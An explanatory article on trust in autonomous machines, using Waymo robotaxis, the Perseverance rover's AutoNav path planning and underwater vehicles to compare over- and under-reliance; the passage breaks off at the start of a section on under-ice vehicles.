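# Autonomous machines in civilian and scientific use, and what their record shows about trust in autonomy

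## What an autonomous machine is, and what it means to trust one

An autonomous machine can choose its own actions towards a set goal for some period without instructions from a person. Civilian and scientific organisations have used such machines for decades. Driverless shuttles run along enclosed tracks at airports, rovers cross the surface of Mars, and uncrewed submersibles survey the sea floor. More recently, driverless cars have begun to carry paying passengers on city streets. In each case somebody had to judge from evidence that the machine was good enough for the task, and then decide how much to leave to it. People have made that judgement badly, both by relying on machines that could not do the job and by restricting capable ones.

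The stakes of trusting an autonomous machine depend on how soon a person could step in and who gets hurt if nobody does. Waymo, the leading driverless taxi company in the United States, completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, about 51,000 a day, according to state data reported in Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). Its staff can advise a car remotely, but Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the typical one-way delay on the connection as about 150 milliseconds for centres in the United States and 250 for those abroad. A reply takes roughly as long again, and the worker needs time in between to understand the scene. At 30 miles per hour, the car travels about 13 metres every second. If a child runs into the road, the software has to brake without help. If it fails, the person it injures may never have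 agreed to any involvement with the car.

NASA's Perseverance rover works under a much longer delay. Mars is on average 225 million kilometres from Earth (Kuthunur, *NASA's Perseverance Mars rover completes its 1st drive planned by AI*), so a radio signal takes about twelve and a half minutes to travel one way. The gap between instructions is longer still, because engineers plan the rover's activities a day at a time. NASA describes the rover as on its own once a drive begins. A bad choice could strand it and end years of research, but would not injure a bystander.

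An autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) beneath an ice shelf may be out of reach for longer than either. It has no cable and follows a stored mission. Sea water blocks ordinary radio signals, sound carries only short messages over a limited range, and the ice keeps the vehicle from surfacing to call its ship. The crew may wait a day or more to learn whether it is coming back, and some vehicles have never returned. When that happens, the crew loses an expensive vehicle and its data, but nobody is aboard to be harmed.

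So the machine that people can reach fastest is also the one most likely to injure somebody. An AUV's owner can decide in advance how much risk of losing the vehicle to accept for a survey. It is much harder to decide on a pedestrian's behalf how much risk of injury is acceptable, and evidence that would satisfy an oceanographer may fall well short of what is needed to trust a machine on a city street.

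### Who steers and who watches

Under remote control, a person steers throughout and the machine only carries out commands. Pilots control a remotely operated vehicle (ROV), an underwater machine on a cable, this way. In remote driving, a distant worker directly steers and brakes a car.

In supervised autonomy, the machine acts on its own while a person watches closely enough to step in before a mistake does damage. Companies testing driverless cars put a safety driver in the vehicle for this purpose. Autonomy is unsupervised when nobody can step in soon enough, so any error the machine can't handle itself may do damage.

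A machine can have a human at the other end of a radio link and still be unsupervised. Waymo's staff provide remote assistance, which means they answer questions or suggest a path while the car keeps driving itself. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) describes a typical case, in which a car stops for a large object in its lane and a worker looks through the car's cameras, recognises an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. Such help gets a stuck car moving, but it comes too late to prevent a collision that is a second away. The staff also could not watch every car, because only about 70 of them were on duty worldwide at any one time for some 3,000 vehicles, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), or one person to roughly 43 cars.

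### Two dimensions in place of one scale

In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues distinguish two everyday senses of autonomy. One is self-sufficiency, a machine's capacity to take care of itself. The other is self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. They object that ranking these arrangements on a single scale from least to most autonomous conflates the two. Engineers can make a machine more self-sufficient, but people decide how much self-directedness to allow it, and they may withhold it even from a capable machine.

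Problems arise when a machine's freedom and competence do not match. Giving a machine a great deal of freedom when it has too little competence is over-trust. Bradshaw and colleagues use the term under-reliance for the opposite case, in which operators give a competent machine little freedom. A machine with little of either is a burden because people have to do most of the work. Even when both are high, operators may be unable to tell what the machine is doing, why, or when it will finish. Bradshaw's co-author David Woods calls this "strong silent automation". Operators who cannot predict a machine are less able to correct it when something goes wrong.

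Their example of under-reliance is the early Mars rovers. NASA feared the cost of a failure, did not fully trust the rovers' more advanced abilities, and had a large team of engineers direct them in detail. The figures in Universe Today's *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone* (2026) fit that account. Spirit and Opportunity used self-navigation for about 5% of their total distance, while Perseverance has used it for about 90%. But the older navigation software was also cruder, so some of the caution may have been justified. Proving under-reliance would require knowing how that software would have handled the drives that engineers planned by hand. A machine that is rarely allowed to act on its own leaves little record of what it could have done, which makes under-reliance hard to detect from the outside.

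Bradshaw and colleagues also criticize ranking machines by "levels of autonomy". They cite a 2012 task force of the US Defense Science Board, which found such levels unproductive as a guide to development. A mission consists of many functions, some running at the same time, and each can divide the work differently between person and computer. No single level describes how Perseverance drives, for example, because engineers mark areas that it must stay inside or keep out of, and the software picks the path between them.

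### What the driving levels mean

The car industry uses numbered levels of automation, which come up in most arguments about driverless cars. SAE International, an association of engineers in the vehicle industries, defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (a system that could drive anywhere a typically skilled person could). Most disputes concern Levels 2 to 4, which differ in what the human still has to do.

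Level 2 is a form of driver assistance in which the software steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver watches the road and remains responsible. If a faulty brake pulls the car to the left, the driver has to notice and either correct the car's course or switch the system off.

A Level 3 system does all the driving in certain conditions, such as a motorway traffic jam. The person in the driver's seat may stop watching, but has to take over when the system signals them to, or when something has plainly broken. In an example from SAE International, a tyre bursts, and the person feels the car lurch and steers it onto the shoulder.

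Level 4 removes that duty. If the same brake is faulty, the software has to detect the pull, correct for it and bring the car to a safe stop, even if everyone inside is asleep. Newly Possible's plain-language guide *Driving Automation Definitions* distinguishes the two levels by why the car prompts someone to drive. Ignoring the prompt may be dangerous at Level 3, while at Level 4 it may only mean that the passenger does not reach the destination.

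From Level 3 upwards, the hardware and software that do all the driving, with no driver expected to watch, are usually called an automated driving system. At Levels 3 and 4, such a system works only under the conditions its manufacturer designed it for, including places, speeds and weather. These conditions are its operating domain, which the industry calls the "operational design domain". One of SAE International's examples is a truck that carries parts from a seaport to a distribution centre 30 miles away, by day only and on prescribed roads. All the conditions must hold at once, so the truck is outside its domain if it is on a prescribed road after dark. A narrow domain does not always mean the system is weak, since a manufacturer may also restrict it for business reasons.

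The domain matters at least as much as the level. Airport shuttles on enclosed courses have met the definition of Level 4 for decades, because barriers keep out nearly everything unexpected. Building a Level 3 car for mixed traffic and bad weather is a far harder technical problem, despite the lower number. SAE International treats the levels as names for different divisions of labour and denies that a higher level is better, which puts it closer to Bradshaw and colleagues than the numbering suggests.

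A level also does not measure performance. The manufacturer assigns it according to what the system is meant to do, and SAE International concedes that no practical set of tests could conclusively verify it. A Level 4 prototype is still Level 4 when a safety driver is ready to intervene, and a person who falls asleep in a Level 3 car still has the duty to take over. A buyer or regulator who learns the level therefore knows who is supposed to handle a failure, but not how often failures happen or whether anyone will handle them.

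### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

A machine's failure rate is a measure of its trustworthiness, which is how reliably it does a given task in given conditions, whatever people believe about it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people use automated equipment, defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help them reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behaviour, meaning what the person actually hands over to the machine. Trust influences reliance but doesn't fully determine it. An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on, and workload or self-confidence can also affect the choice.

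Lee and See plot a person's trust against a machine's capability. Trust is well calibrated on the diagonal, where it matches capability. Points above the diagonal represent over-trust, and points below it represent distrust. Bradshaw and colleagues apply "over-trust" to the freedom people actually give a machine. That usage suits a historical record better, because logs and crash reports show what people did more clearly than what they felt. In this behavioural sense, calibrated trust is reliance that matches a machine's trustworthiness, and under-trust is reliance that falls short of it.

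In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named three ways that people go wrong with automation. Misuse is relying on it too much, which can lead people to monitor it poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing it, and they found that false alarms were a common cause. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a job without regard for the effect on the people who must work alongside the machine. This last category is useful because it places some of the blame for misuse and disuse on whoever set up the job.

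Lee and See give examples of both errors. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for at least a day before running aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Disuse can also reduce safety. Kraus (2019), in *The more you know*, gives the example of drivers who distrust an automated system and drive themselves when the system would have driven more safely.

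An invented example shows how the harms compare. Suppose a self-driving cart carries goods around a factory yard. It completes 98 of every 100 trips without a mishap in dry weather, but only 80 in snow. A human driver completes 95 in either. The factory needs 100 trips made in dry weather and 100 in snow.

| Who makes the trips | Mishaps, dry | Mishaps, snow | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cart, always | 2 | 20 | 22 |
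| Human driver, always | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Cart when dry, human driver in snow | 2 | 5 | 7 |

Using the cart for everything is misuse, and it results in 15 more mishaps than the best arrangement. Leaving it parked is disuse, and it results in three more. The manager who gets down to seven mishaps uses the cart only in dry weather, which in effect gives it an operating domain.

The cart's average over all 200 trips, 89%, is accurate but a poor guide to when to use it. A manager who knew only that figure would compare it with the human driver's 95% and never use the cart. This manager lacks what Lee and See call specificity, which is trust in a particular function or moment instead of in the machine as a whole. Lee and See also call for resolution, which means that a large change in what a machine can do should produce a comparably large change in trust. Someone who trusted the cart only slightly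 less in snow would show poor resolution.

People who are inclined to trust automation can still be well calibrated. In one experiment that Lee and See review, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, compared with 18.7% for the others. A single result is weak evidence, but it counts against the assumption that wary users are always safer.

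Real operators rarely have figures as clear as the cart's, so they must infer trustworthiness from whatever information they can get. Lee and See sort that information into performance (what the machine has done so far), process (how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation) and purpose (what its designers built it for, and whether people are using it that way). A robotaxi company can point to millions of trips, but a team with one AUV and a handful of missions under ice must rely more on its understanding of the vehicle and the conditions it will meet. Trust based on only one kind of information tends to be fragile. For example, a robotaxi's impressive record in one city is weaker evidence in a place with different roads and weather.

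### Who judges on American roads

An institute that sends an autonomous underwater vehicle under the ice can largely decide for itself how much risk to accept, because it would bear the loss. On public roads, autonomous vehicles put strangers at risk, and government bodies help decide how much risk is acceptable.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle regulator, sets safety standards, investigates suspected defects and oversees recalls. In a recall, a manufacturer formally notifies NHTSA that vehicles have a safety defect and provides a remedy. For a driverless car, the remedy may be a software update that doesn't require a trip to a garage. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the standards, and NHTSA does not approve each new model before it goes on sale, so much of its work on automated driving begins after something has gone wrong.

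The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is a separate federal agency that investigates accidents and determines their probable cause. It can recommend changes to companies and regulators but cannot require them.

States mostly decide whether companies may operate driverless cars. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the permits that companies need to test the cars on public roads and then to deploy them, and it can suspend or revoke those permits. The California Public Utilities Commission separately authorises companies to carry passengers. A company whose car injures someone in San Francisco may therefore lose its permit to drive there within weeks, when the federal investigation into the cause has barely begun.

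## How a Mars rover chooses its path, and when its operators let it

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California built and operates the Perseverance rover. JPL needs no permit to drive on Mars, and a crash would hurt nobody, so its engineers can decide for themselves how much of each drive to leave to the software. They have left most of it, partly because using the software takes them little time and partly because it proved capable, though only the second reason has to do with trust.

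### A day's instructions

Because of the signal delay, engineers cannot steer Perseverance from live pictures. They send a plan for a whole Martian day, or sol, and look at the results afterwards. A sol is about 40 minutes longer than a day on Earth, and missions count sols from landing.

*Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign*, by Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues, describes the routine for planning a drive. An analyst checks the data from the previous drive to see whether a fault stopped it early, whether all the wheels are on the ground and whether any hazard is visible near the rover. The analyst then gives a "Go" or "No-Go" for further driving. After a Go, the rover planners, the engineers who write the drive commands, build a three-dimensional model of the nearby ground from the rover's latest photographs. They choose the first stretch themselves, up to about 30 metres, and simulate how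 the rover would behave on it. Beyond that, they hand over to AutoNav, the rover's self-driving system, and give it waypoints no more than about 120 metres apart.

Rover planners have long simulated drives before sending them. *Distributed Cognition and the Experience of Presence in the Mars Exploration Rover* describes how planners for Spirit and Opportunity ran simulations while writing each sequence of commands, then waited many hours to learn what had happened. But a simulation is limited by the quality of its map, and away from ground that the rover has photographed, planners depend on images from orbit, in which one pixel typically covers 30 to 60 centimetres. JPL's *Perseverance AutoNav Avoids a Boulder* (2023) shows AutoNav steering around a 35-centimetre rock on sol 854, and a rock that size fills about one pixel in an orbital image.

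The team plans five days a week, so Friday's plan usually covers three sols, and planners can't know exactly where the rover will start the second and third. In spring 2022, during a fast, month-long trip across the floor of Jezero Crater, they went further and added waypoints to a drive before they had any data from the previous sol. The rover covered 699.9 metres over three sols this way.

### From photographs to a path

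AutoNav's path planner is called ENav, short for Enhanced Autonomous Navigation. About once a metre as the rover drives, cameras on its mast take a pair of photographs from slightly different positions. A second computer, which handles only images, compares the two to calculate the distance to each visible patch of ground. ENav uses those distances to build a height map, a grid with one height for each small square of ground.

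ENav then lays out a branching set of possible paths across the map, looking up to 15 metres ahead according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years* (2025). It ranks them by how promising they look before checking whether they are safe. *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* (2020) explains that the safety check takes a lot of computing, so ENav applies it only to the paths near the top of the list. At a cut-off, it takes the best path it has checked. *MLNav* (2022) points out that a better path may lie below the cut-off. If the only safe path is at the very bottom, ENav has to check every other one first.

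The safety check, called Approximate Clearance Evaluation (ACE), works out the worst case for how the rover's six wheels and jointed suspension will settle on rough ground. Predicting exactly how they will settle takes many rounds of calculation, and the rover's processor is too slow to do that for every path (Otsu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018, *Fast Approximate Clearance Evaluation for Rovers with Articulated Suspension Systems*).

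For each position along a path, ACE draws a box around the ground that each wheel might touch and finds the highest and lowest points inside it. Each of the three wheels on a side of the rover could be at its highest or lowest point, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 extreme arrangements. As a wheel rises, each suspension angle either only increases or only decreases, so ACE can find the largest and smallest angles by checking just those eight. It then uses those angles to calculate the steepest tilt and the smallest gap under the rover's belly. If either breaks a limit, ENav treats the position as unsafe.

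As a hypothetical example that ignores tilt, suppose the rover's belly rides 60 centimetres above level ground, a 35-centimetre rock lies between the wheels, and the ground the wheels might touch has dips up to 10 centimetres deep. In the worst case, every wheel drops into a 10-centimetre dip, which lowers the belly to 50 centimetres and leaves 15 centimetres of clearance above the rock. If the operators require 10 centimetres, ENav accepts the path. With dips of 20 centimetres, the worst-case clearance falls to 5 centimetres and ENav rejects the path, even if the wheels would in fact have missed the deepest dips.

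Otsu and colleagues deliberately accept such false alarms because a false alarm only causes a detour, while a missed hazard could end the mission, since nobody can go to Mars to repair a rover. But too many false alarms make a planner useless, and the older software on Spirit, Opportunity and Curiosity had this problem. It treated the rover as a single point and enlarged every obstacle by the rover's radius, so the rover could never straddle a rock small enough to pass safely beneath it. The software frequently found no way through ground where rocks covered 10% of the surface, and in Jezero Crater they cover as much as 15 to 20%.

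ACE's guarantee holds only if the true height of the ground under each wheel lies within the assumed bounds, so ACE cannot protect the rover from hazards missing from the height map. Otsu and colleagues note that the bounds may need to allow for errors in the camera measurements and for wheels that slip or sink.

While ENav plans the route ahead, another program, called visual odometry, measures how far the rover has actually moved. It compares photographs taken before and after a short movement, tracking features on the ground between them. If the wheels have turned far enough to cover a metre but the photographs show half a metre of progress, the rover is slipping by 50%. *Roving on the Edge*, by Maimone, Verma and colleagues, reports that Perseverance has used visual odometry for over 99% of its driving.

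A drive usually ends because time runs out. Driving time is limited because the motors have to be warm, the Sun has to be high enough to stay out of the cameras' view, and the rover generally has to stand still to communicate. ENav also halts the rover when it finds no safe path, and the motor controls halt it when a wheel jams or draws too much current. JPL logs all of these stops as "faults", but Verma, Maimone and colleagues, in *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission*, regard most of them as normal. They expect every AutoNav drive to end with a time-limit fault, since that means the rover used all the time it had. Counting faults would therefore be a bad way to measure how often the software fails.

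### What people keep for themselves

The planners decide where the rover should go and set limits on its tilt and slip. ENav's map holds only the shape of the ground. According to NASA, AutoNav handles large rocks and steep slopes well but does not detect hazards such as sand. The planners therefore draw keep-out zones, which the rover must not enter, around suspected sand traps. They also draw them around sample tubes and scientific targets.

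A keep-out zone can stop the rover even when the way is clear. On sol 385, the last of a three-sol weekend plan, Perseverance had to pass between two craters whose rims the planners had marked as keep-out zones. It had driven about 470 metres since its position was last confirmed. Small errors in visual odometry had added up over that distance, and ENav could not guarantee that any path through the gap would avoid both zones. The rover stopped after 14 metres. The planners had expected this, and once they had new photographs, they corrected its position estimate and sent it through.

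Planners also choose ground that suits the software. For the 2022 dash, they chose a 4.8-kilometre route around a field of sand ripples and rocky outcrops over a 2.4-kilometre route through it. AutoNav had already handled terrain like that on the longer route, and they expected it to cover 200 to 250 metres a sol there. On the shorter route, they expected many sols of less than 50 metres. They forecast 22 drives and needed 24, including one cut short by a software crash. AutoNav planned 94.8% of the distance. The forecast is better evidence of calibrated trust than the distance records, because the team predicted how well the software would do on particular ground and was nearly right. The choice of route also means that some of AutoNav's good record comes from people keeping it away from ground where it would have performed worse.

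JPL is just as careful about new software. In 2016, it started developing an onboard planner that adjusts the rover's schedule when activities run late or the battery behaves unexpectedly. Testing began in October 2021, and the planner entered use two years later, according to JPL (2025).

### Three quarters or nine tenths?

JPL often says Perseverance has done more than 90% of its driving autonomously. Verma and colleagues break down the rover's distance by drive mode up to sol 1265, in September 2024.

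| Drive mode | What the software does about hazards | Metres | Share of distance | Metres per hour |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full avoidance | Maps the ground and steers around them | 22,332 | 75.08% | 92 |
| Guarded | Maps the ground and stops in front of them | 180 | 0.61% | 102 |
| Unguarded, mapping on | Maps the ground but does not use the map to judge safety | 4,554 | 15.31% | 100 |
| Unguarded, mapping off | Nothing | 2,721 | 9.15% | 100 |

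The two unguarded rows together make up 24.46% of the distance. (The published shares add up to slightly more than 100%.) Verma and colleagues reach their figure of over 90% by counting full avoidance, guarded driving and unguarded driving with mapping on, which total 91%. They state this definition, but press releases omit it.

In the third row, the rover follows a path that people chose and would not steer around a hazard on its own map. If autonomy means choosing one's own actions towards a goal, that row's 15.31% does not belong in the total, and the autonomous share is about three quarters. An earlier paper, *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023), worded the claim more carefully. It said that AutoNav had been "used to evaluate" 88% of the first 17.7 kilometres, a phrase that also covers drives the software mapped but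 did not steer.

The lower figure has held up. By sol 1710, in December 2025, full avoidance still accounted for 75.28% of the distance. Between the two counts, Perseverance climbed out of the crater over some of its hardest ground, and the distances driven in each mode imply that it used full avoidance for about 78% of that stretch.

### Why Curiosity drove itself so little

Curiosity, which landed in 2012, has driven itself for about 6% of its distance, according to Robotics Center's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026). That is far below Perseverance's share, whether 75% or 90% is used for the comparison. The difference may suggest that JPL came to trust its software far more in the years between the two landings.

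The software's effect on driving speed changed at least as much. Spirit, Opportunity and Curiosity had to stop for about two minutes at each step while a single computer processed the images, and Rankin and colleagues estimate that autonomous driving could make those rovers four to ten times slower overall. Perseverance has a second computer that processes images while the rover is moving. As the table shows, full avoidance is only about 8% slower than unguarded driving. In a four-hour drive, the rover would cover roughly 370 metres instead of 400. If it were slowed as much as the earlier rovers, it would cover between 40 and 100 metres.

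A team can trust a tool and still avoid it because it wastes most of the day. Verma and colleagues say operators so often choose autonomous driving because it is about as fast as driving without autonomy. This weakens the case for treating the older rovers as examples of disuse of automation, since a team that trusted the software might have used it just as rarely.

Rankin and colleagues also attribute Curiosity's low figure to wheel damage and to the priority its team gave to collecting samples. Perseverance's software can also handle terrain that the old planner could not. In summer 2023 the rover crossed Snowdrift Peak, a boulder field about half a kilometre wide. The straight-line route measured 520 metres, but the rover drove 759, with much of the extra distance spent on detours around rocks that were not visible from orbit. In JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA’s Perseverance Do More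 Science on Mars* (2023), Tyler Del Sesto, who had spent seven years developing AutoNav, says the crossing took six driving sols and estimates that Curiosity would probably have needed twelve more.

The computer got faster, the planner got better, and the two missions had different terrain and priorities. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time. The safest reading is that trust was necessary, because no team would let software it thought dangerous drive 300 metres when it could not intervene, but that more trust alone would not have raised the share from 6% to 75%.

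### Too cautious for the terrain

When Perseverance landed, its settings allowed AutoNav to climb tilts of no more than 16 degrees. Maimone and colleagues trace that limit to the worst performance of Scarecrow, a test version of Curiosity, in pure sand dunes. The limit hardly mattered for three years, because most of the crater floor was flatter than that. On sol 1096, in March 2024, the rover reached ground that was steeper, rockier or both. AutoNav could find no path that satisfied its settings, so planners guided the rover by hand for two months.

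The operators got the rover through, so the settings had ruled out passable routes, which is a case of under-trust. Later drives support that reading, because Perseverance drove itself on slopes of more than 20 degrees after engineers loosened the limits. Still, I would not call the original limit foolish, since it was based on the worst ground anyone had tested, nobody had yet driven in Jezero, and for three years it had almost no downside.

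JPL set up a group to revise the settings. The group ran many simulated drives under randomly varied conditions to show that a higher tilt limit would not harm overall performance. It also proposed software changes. The new version went into use in August 2025 with some features switched off. Engineers had removed motors from the rover's test twin on Earth for endurance trials and could not finish testing those features on it, so JPL chose to wait before using them.

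Three steering motors had faulted earlier, on sols 896, 897 and 899 in August 2023, and caution about tilt could not have prevented these faults. In the first two cases, the wheels were pushing against rocks and could not finish turning. Verma and colleagues compare these rocks to icebergs because most of their bulk is held fast below the surface, where a height map made from photographs cannot show it.

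The motor controls stopped the wheels, as they should, but some of the stalls over the following months made brakes close while a motor was still moving too fast. JPL allows each motor only five such events over the whole mission, and one steering motor had three within 156 sols. Driving stopped while engineers traced the problem to pairs of brakes that shared a control channel. They changed nine settings to fix it. Some months later, during the climb to the crater rim, those changes caused false alarms about motor current, and the engineers had to adjust the settings again.

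### Loose sand and blank ground

The climb began in September 2024 on a slope of 15 to 20 degrees called Summerland Trail. The planners had expected an easy drive because the ground looked like terrain that both rovers had crossed before, but it was much looser than it looked. On drive after drive, the rover stopped automatically because its wheels slipped more than the set limit, even after planners raised that limit. They tried driving across the slope and backwards, and eventually reached firmer ground on the northern side, where rocks were poking through. At a later site the slip exceeded 94% and the science team gave up on its target.

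Near the top, Perseverance had a different problem. Visual odometry needs features to follow, and it failed 34 times on a 75-metre stretch of ground that had too few. Those failures make up 42% of all that Maimone and colleagues count up to December 2025. Over the mission, visual odometry has worked 99.83% of the time. Two drives stopped early. For the third, planners switched off the usual protection and required only one successful measurement every 20 metres. They chose that distance because the rover is designed to be able to free itself even after its wheels have turned through 20 metres without moving it forward. The ground was also firm. After 26 metres the rover reached ground with more texture, and visual odometry recovered.

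The same weakness probably ended the mission of Ingenuity, the small helicopter that travelled to Mars with Perseverance. JPL had expected at most five flights, and Ingenuity made 72, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026). It tracked its motion by following features on the ground through a downward-facing camera. On its last flight, in January 2024, it was above nearly featureless sand ripples. Without reliable tracking, it landed hard and damaged its rotor blades, so it could not fly again. A rover that loses track of its motion can stop and wait for advice from Earth, but a helicopter in the air still has to land using the navigation system that has just failed.

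### Longer drives and a new way to find position

On 19 June 2025 Perseverance drove a record 411.7 metres in one sol, using full hazard avoidance for 403 of them. The drive took about 4 hours and 24 minutes, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025), so the rover was moving at close to its usual speed. The extra distance came from a longer driving day. The team started the drive as soon as the motors were warm and used the tilt of the ground to work out how late the rover could continue before sunlight entered its cameras.

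Uncertainty about its position, which had stopped the rover on sol 385, remained the main limit on how far it could go without help. On a long drive, its estimate of where it was could be wrong by up to 35 metres. People on Earth then had to match its photographs to orbital images, which could take a day or more. In February 2026 the rover began doing this itself. Its software compares a panorama with a stored orbital map and finds the position to within about 25 centimetres in roughly two minutes. JPL tested the method on data from 264 earlier stops before relying on it, and it found the right position every time.

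The program runs on a fast commercial processor that Perseverance originally used to communicate with Ingenuity. The processor's memory is not protected against radiation, and Maimone and colleagues found at least 46 memory cells that did not reliably hold data. The software now avoids those cells and runs the calculation more than once. The rover accepts a position only if two answers agree to within about 10 centimetres. In the first operational use, one attempt failed with a memory error and the next two matched. Repeating the calculation guards against random memory errors, but a flaw in the matching method would produce the same wrong answer each time. The 264 earlier stops are better evidence of whether the method has such a flaw.

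By 11 October 2026, Perseverance had driven 45.22 kilometres, further than any other vehicle on another world, according to Engadget's *NASA's Perseverance rover breaks record for off-world driving distance*.

### Waypoints from a language model

ENav chooses the path between waypoints, but people had always chosen the waypoints themselves. For two drives in December 2025, JPL had Claude, a family of AI models made by Anthropic, choose them instead. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes the trial. The models received the orbital images and slope data that human planners use, identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous route with waypoints. Engineers then ran the commands through a digital twin, a software replica of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables before sending the commands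 to Mars. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

Two successful drives are very little evidence of how often such a plan would go wrong, but JPL did not need much because it was not relying on Claude alone. The digital twin could catch commands that the rover's software would mishandle, and the rover was still mapping the ground and comparing paths as it drove. If Claude had put a waypoint behind a wall of boulders, the result would probably have been a "no path" stop and the loss of an afternoon's driving.

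Sand is more worrying because AutoNav does not detect it. The rover depends on whoever plans the route to keep it away from sand, and a simulation would not reveal the danger if its terrain model treated loose ground as firm. The slip limit would then be the main protection left, as it was on Summerland Trail after human planners misread the slope.

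## Underwater vehicles with and without a cable

Engineers hear from a Mars rover by radio every day, but sea water absorbs radio waves within a short distance. A submerged vehicle therefore cannot pick up GPS, send pictures by radio or receive commands from a satellite. Ran, a research submersible that belonged to the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, could use satellite, radio and WiFi links only while it was floating. Under water it relied on sound, which reached its ship from 2 to 3 kilometres away, according to the University of Gothenburg's *Ran*. An underwater vehicle has to operate on its own unless its crew runs a cable to it for closer contact.

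### What a cable gives the pilot

The cable of a conventional ROV carries electricity down and live video up, so the vehicle does not depend on a battery and a pilot can stop it as soon as something looks wrong.

In *Field Trials of the Nereus Hybrid Underwater Robotic Vehicle*, Bowen, Yoerger and colleagues describe how a crew works during a dive. In 2009 they took Nereus, a vehicle from the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution (WHOI) in Massachusetts, to the Mariana Trench in the Pacific. Nereus used a thin optical fibre instead of a heavy cable, but the crew operated it as a remotely operated vehicle (ROV). The pilot watched the camera pictures and the vehicle's position on a sonar map of the sea floor, and moved a robot arm with a hand control. Scientists watched the same pictures and decided with the pilot where to go and what to collect.

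ROVs commonly have software that holds depth and heading automatically. The pilot sets both, and the software adjusts the thrusters to maintain them while the pilot works the arm. Even a remotely controlled machine can therefore handle one function by itself.

On one dive, the crew took Nereus to hot springs on an underwater mountain, where the rising water created strong, shifting currents. The vehicle's response surprised the crew, but they worked out a new approach during the dive and got their samples. Nobody could have written instructions for these currents in advance, because nobody had expected them.

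Keeping the crew in control takes ship time. On its deepest dive, to 10,903 metres, Nereus spent only 10 hours and 40 minutes on the bottom, but a ship had to stay with it for the full 25 hours and 38 minutes it was under water.

A heavy cable also limits where the vehicle can go. Steel-reinforced cables longer than about 7,000 metres cannot support their own weight in sea water, and cables made of lighter materials such as Kevlar are thick, create drag and need bulky winches. A typical ROV can travel only a few hundred feet sideways, according to WHOI's *HROV Nereid Under Ice*. Slides from UNOLS, the organisation that coordinates American academic research ships, describe further problems in drifting sea ice. An icebreaker has to move with the ice, so the ROV's working area, about 500 metres across, moves too. Ice can damage the cable, and a conventional ROV cannot return without it. A cable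 can also snag on rocks or wreckage and trap the vehicle.

### Following a stored mission

An AUV follows a stored mission that sets its route, depth and measurements, and its batteries limit its range. Ran could cover 300 kilometres or run for 36 hours. Autosub Long Range, a British AUV, has a range of 2,000 kilometres and can stay out for weeks, which saves a lot of ship time and fuel (National Oceanography Centre's *What Are Autonomous Underwater Vehicles?*).

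*Robotic exploration beneath the ice* (King, 2021) explains how an AUV finds its way without GPS, using dead reckoning. The vehicle starts from a known position and tracks its heading with a gyroscope and its speed with a Doppler sonar, which measures the change in pitch of sound echoing off the sea floor. If it travels north at 2 metres per second for 1,000 seconds, it should be 2 kilometres north of where it started. But if the heading is wrong by a tenth of a degree, it will also be about 3.5 metres off to one side, and such errors grow with distance, as they do in a rover's visual odometry. Ran's system kept the error below 0.08% of the distance travelled, or 80 metres after 100 kilometres.

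The vehicle also has to avoid obstacles that nobody has mapped. King describes an AUV called nupiri muka, which belongs to a team in Tasmania and points a vertical fan of sonar beams ahead of itself. If something is in the way, the software first tries to steer the vehicle above or below it. If that fails, it turns the vehicle back towards its starting point.

Without a cable, a crew can use sound to order a vehicle to abandon its mission, but not to guide it around a rock. Nereus sent a short report on its position and condition every 30 to 45 seconds. Sound travels at about 1,500 metres per second in sea water, so a message from 10 kilometres down takes nearly seven seconds to arrive.

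Engineers therefore program the vehicle to respond to faults on its own. In open water, the usual last resort is to drop weights, which makes the vehicle light enough to float up even if its motor has failed. At the surface, it can fix its position by GPS and call the ship. Nereus waited 30 minutes after losing contact before it dropped its weights, so that the crew could move the ship out of the way (Marine Technology Reporter's *Deep Sea UV Implodes in Kermadec Trench* (2014)). A second timer acted after six hours.

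Seven hours into a mission in the North Sea in 1999, a software bug left Autosub1 circling at its working depth in an oval 125 metres long. The crew found it easily by listening for its acoustic beacon. Griffiths and Trembanis (2007) use this fault as a worked example in *Eliciting expert judgement for the probability of AUV loss*. One expert judged that such a fault would lead to the loss of the vehicle about once in 1,000 times in open water, once in ten under sea ice and seven times in ten under an ice shelf. The figures are only one person's opinion, but the reasoning behind the large differences is clear, since nobody could go and fetch the vehicle from under an ice shelf.

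### When the surface is out of reach

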